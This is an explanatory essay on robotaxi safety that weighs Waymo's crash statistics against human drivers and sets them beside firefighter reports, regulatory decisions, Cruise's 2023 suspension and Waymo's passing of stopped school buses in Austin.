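In several American cities, car safety now depends partly on AI safety because AI systems drive some of the taxis. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 still had an operator at the wheel. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a robotaxi service in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. It has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but firefighters and school officials have recorded dangerous behaviour that rarely shows up in crash statistics.

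### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
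| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The figures for average drivers come from a simple multiplication:

expected crashes = human crash rate per mile × Waymo's miles

Choosing a human crash rate for comparison is difficult. Waymo uses police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the comparison would still show about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars. It includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

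The 95 per cent figure is based on only three crashes. By chance there could have been more, but a standard calculation puts the plausible upper limit at just under nine, which is still about 85 per cent below 58. Noema reports that Waymo was not at fault in any of the three. In one, a driver doing about 98 miles an hour started a seven-car pile-up that involved an empty Waymo. In a Waymo (2026) analysis of 220 million miles from three months earlier, the reduction was 94 per cent.

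These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study broadly supports them. The main problem for Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, was that robotaxi companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. The researchers read the official descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 per cent of them. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

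By this count, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. Results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

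The study ended in 2024 and covers no driverless trips on freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The study also has no crash rates for Waymo's competitors, such as Tesla and Zoox. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily.

### What the averages leave open

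In January 2026, before that study came out, the journalist Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo's safety record was not yet convincing. One of his experts, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one every 64 million. American drivers travel about 80 million miles for every death.

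The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that these two figures measure different things. One counts deaths, and the other counts Waymo's involvements in fatal crashes, each of which can involve several cars. If we count involvement for both, human drivers are involved in one fatal crash every 56 million miles, so Waymo does slightly better.

Two fatal crashes are too few for either calculation to settle the question. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 273 million miles to show that it was no deadlier than average. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman says it would take a billion miles to know. Waymo's director of safety research agrees that there isn't enough mileage to judge deaths alone.

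Zipper's other doubts are of uneven strength:

- Empty cars. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But airbags can deploy in an empty car, and the airbag figures show the same 82 per cent reduction as the injury figures.
- Software updates. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a new version could be much worse than the old one. New settings raise a similar problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its cars and suspended highway driving after several of them entered stretches closed for construction.
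- More driving. If self-driving cars were 20 per cent safer but people drove 30 per cent more, crashes would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). At Waymo's measured rate for injury crashes, though, driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. The worry is stronger for passengers who would otherwise take a train or bus, a possibility Zipper also raised with Streetsblog NYC (2026).

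Taxi passengers might also want to know how Waymo compares with taxi drivers rather than with all drivers, including drunk and teenage ones. Waymo says no public data exist for this comparison. A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but Miller (2026) says this is wrong. Waymo had only three such crashes in 271 million miles, so its rate could be significantly higher only if New York's for-hire drivers had fewer than about one per 440 million miles. That is hard to believe, because American drivers as a whole have about one death per 80 million miles.

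The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the city streets where they operate. It does not yet cover deaths, freeways or other companies' cars.

### What San Francisco's firefighters wrote down

Shortly after four in the morning on 5 April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire came up behind a refuse lorry stopped in its lane. A driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, approached in the other lane and stopped beside the lorry. The engine could not get past until the refuse collector ran back and moved the lorry.

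A firefighter described this on the form for unusual occurrences. The San Francisco Fire Department passed these forms up its chain of command, and senior officers added notes. One wrote that June, "These things are going to hurt someone." By April 2023 officers were calling the cars a daily problem, and one suggested asking the state to end the programme.

Mission Local (2023), a neighbourhood news site, published more than a dozen of the reports in May and counted 55 by 8 August. In one, a firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it from advancing on a crew and their hoses. In another, a Waymo blocked a fire station for more than eight minutes while a firefighter talked to a remote employee. During a storm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it up the street; the transport agency had already cut the power.

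Few of these incidents would count as crashes, and none injured anyone badly enough to affect Waymo's serious-injury rate. But blocking a fire engine can harm people nowhere near the car. Later that August, a fire department report blamed two stationary Cruise cars for delaying an ambulance whose patient died. Cruise replied that its video showed the ambulance had room to pass.

The city could not order the companies to do anything about it. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The fire chief and other officials therefore took their evidence to a CPUC meeting on 7 August 2023. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless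 service began, and thought the true number was probably much higher. The companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, and the state did not collect this information or set any limit.

Without those figures, the city could not calculate an incident rate. It knew that most of the incidents it had recorded involved other companies' cars, but not whether this was because Waymo's cars drove better or drove less.

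Waymo told the meeting that it had trained 2,500 emergency workers, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. City officials replied that they wanted the cars themselves to recognise caution tape and to keep away from an emergency as soon as somebody marked the area on a digital map.

Three days later, the commission voted 3–1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains that the companies could already offer such rides for free. The vote therefore mattered mainly because it gave them a commercial reason to expand.

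CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's application, shows why the firefighters' evidence had so little influence. Staff checked whether the application was complete and its plan for protecting passengers was reasonable. The commission's rules barred formal protests that rested on policy objections or tried to reopen an earlier decision, so staff treated the city's protest as an ordinary comment. The city had a forum, in Bovens's sense, but its complaint was mainly about danger to people outside the car. The commission acknowledged the problem and promised to consider it in later rules.

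SFMTA, the city's transport agency, later complained that the commission had evidence of more than 50 cases of interference with emergency workers and still set no conditions. A week after the vote, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire engine and the two collided. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

The firefighters eventually got much of what they had asked for. Since July 2026, a California law signed in 2024 has required companies to answer an emergency telephone line and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official message. Police, who previously had no driver to ticket, can also issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The reports probably helped bring this about, though the law took effect more than four years after Engine 12 got stuck behind the refuse lorry.

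### The traffic-cone protests

In July 2023, before the commission's vote, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that a traffic cone placed on the bonnet of a driverless car would immobilise it until somebody removed the cone. Members posted videos showing how to do it. Waymo called this vandalism, although the cones did no lasting damage.

The protest was weak evidence about safety. A car that stops when something unexpected is on its bonnet may be doing the right thing, and the activists also opposed cars in general, so they would probably have objected to a perfectly safe robotaxi. But anyone could repeat the test, as with Twitter's photo previews, and the videos showed the dispute to people who would not have read a fire department form.

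Firefighters also put the trick to practical use on 28 July, when they placed a cone on a Cruise car that had driven dangerously close to their engine. A Cruise employee asked them to remove it so that the company could move the car remotely, but the firefighter in charge refused to until someone came in person. Cones gave people on the street some control over cars that otherwise only the company could control, though a prankster could just as easily use one to strand a passenger.

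### How Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and drove away. She fell in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her before stopping. The car was programmed to pull over after a collision, and it began to do so while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

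Cruise met state officials the next day. According to California DMV (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists the grounds, which include the danger of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

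Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It later admitted responsibility in a settlement with the Justice Department and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The decisive evidence in this case came from the car's own cameras. Firefighters' reports had given plenty of warning that Cruise's cars handled emergencies badly, but they could not have revealed this fault. The DMV could act quickly because it could suspend a permit without first proving its case in court. The CPUC had a similar power but had not used it in response to the firefighters' complaints. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the DMV's decision and again urged the CPUC to reverse its approval.

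### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. Between the start of the school year in August 2025 and late November, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 instances of Waymo cars driving past while the sign was out. In one recording, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

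The school district sent its evidence to Waymo and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, saying it had already updated the software. At least five of the 19 cases had happened after an update. The district could send Waymo citations, as it does to other owners, but had no power to suspend the service, and Texas law prevents cities from regulating self-driving cars.

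NHTSA had more power to act. It had opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, and it also demanded information from the company about the Austin cases. In December Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars, and it could repair the whole fleet remotely. Zipper notes that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suspected that an earlier update had caused the fault.

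The district then recorded further violations, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. A recall does not guarantee that the first repair will work. The cameras let the district check the repair against what the cars did on the street instead of relying on the company's tests.

Human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year, so the recordings do not show that Waymo was worse per mile. A district police official pointed out that 98 per cent of drivers who receive one citation never get another, whereas Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses. The comparison is not quite fair, because one company's fleet meets far more school buses than one motorist does. But every car in the fleet runs nearly the same software, so repeated violations suggest a common fault that an engineer can fix.

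### Knowledge from inside the car

Before companies remove the driver, they employ people to sit at the wheel and intervene when the software makes a mistake. In *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Mengdi Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 of these safety drivers. The drivers described learning to work with defective software and adjusting their view of what the car could do as they gained experience. They also had to bear risks created by decisions elsewhere in the industry, and they had limited career prospects.

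This is the kind of lived knowledge that Becerra Sandoval and Jing mean, and companies need it because a driver may sense trouble long before a crash happens. But these drivers were paid employees with reason to worry about their jobs, and their experience comes from test cars in 2023 or earlier. In cars without a safety driver, the company's remote staff are the nearest equivalent. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help at junctions where the traffic lights were out faster than these staff could respond, and some of the cars blocked traffic. Waymo said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions, and no car crashed.

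Passengers and other road users also film the cars. Passero's 2026 analysis of 87 left turns used footage from users. Such videos can show a hesitation or confusing manoeuvre that never leads to a crash report, but they cannot establish how common these events are, because people choose what to film and post.

### A wider definition of safety

Crash rates and local reports can both be accurate, so the disagreement is partly about what should count as safe driving. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued that industry standards were too narrow. These standards mostly call for engineers to identify hazards and reduce the risk from each, and they assume a person is supervising the car. A car with no driver also has to recognise when conditions are beyond its abilities, deal with other people on the street, and respect legal and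 ethical limits. Koopman and Widen would therefore judge safety by whether a car stays within all of these constraints, not only by its total risk.

By this definition, a fleet that keeps passing stopped school buses has a safety problem even if it has never hit a child and its average safety record is excellent. That seems right, because waiting for a child's death to confirm the fault would be indefensible. It is harder to decide what to do when a car breaks one constraint but prevents many injuries. Human drivers break these constraints constantly, and taking a robotaxi off the road usually means that a person drives instead.

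Disabled people have an especially strong interest in robotaxis. In 2023, 38 organisations and individuals supported Waymo's application to the CPUC, including the American Council of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Blind passengers have long complained that ride-hailing drivers refuse to carry their guide dogs, and the Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in 2025. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse them, so it offers these passengers the kind of service that Black travellers used the Green Book to find, where they would not be turned away.

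But San Francisco's Mayor's Office of Disability joined the city's protest, which asked for a workshop on disability access. Passengers who stay in their wheelchairs need a ramp or lift, which Waymo's converted Jaguars lack. People with disabilities were therefore on both sides of the dispute, and neither side could speak for all of them.

### What delay costs

Local opposition can lead to more deaths if it keeps safer cars off the road. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a death or serious injury than expected over 271 million miles, or about one fewer every five million miles. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If the whole fleet had stopped for those three months and average drivers had covered the same distance, there would have been roughly ten more such crashes. The increase would be smaller if some passengers had taken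 a bus or stayed at home, or if much of that distance was empty driving between fares.

This is a strong argument against banning Waymo's cars, but a much weaker one against the changes that firefighters and school officials mostly wanted. Keeping cars away from a burning building reduces their total mileage very little. Even Austin's request, which Waymo refused, covered only a few hours on school days. The argument is also a weak defense of Cruise, whose mileage was not available for the independent comparison.

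Nobody can make the same calculation for blocked fire engines, because there is no public count of the minutes lost or the outcomes for the people waiting. In August 2023, John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who approved the expansion, conceded in a CPUC press release that the data to judge the cars against human drivers did not yet exist. Waymo and independent researchers have since supplied much of that data for crashes. A regulator could collect data on delays to emergency services by requiring companies to report every unexpected stop, how long it lasted and how far the fleet had driven.
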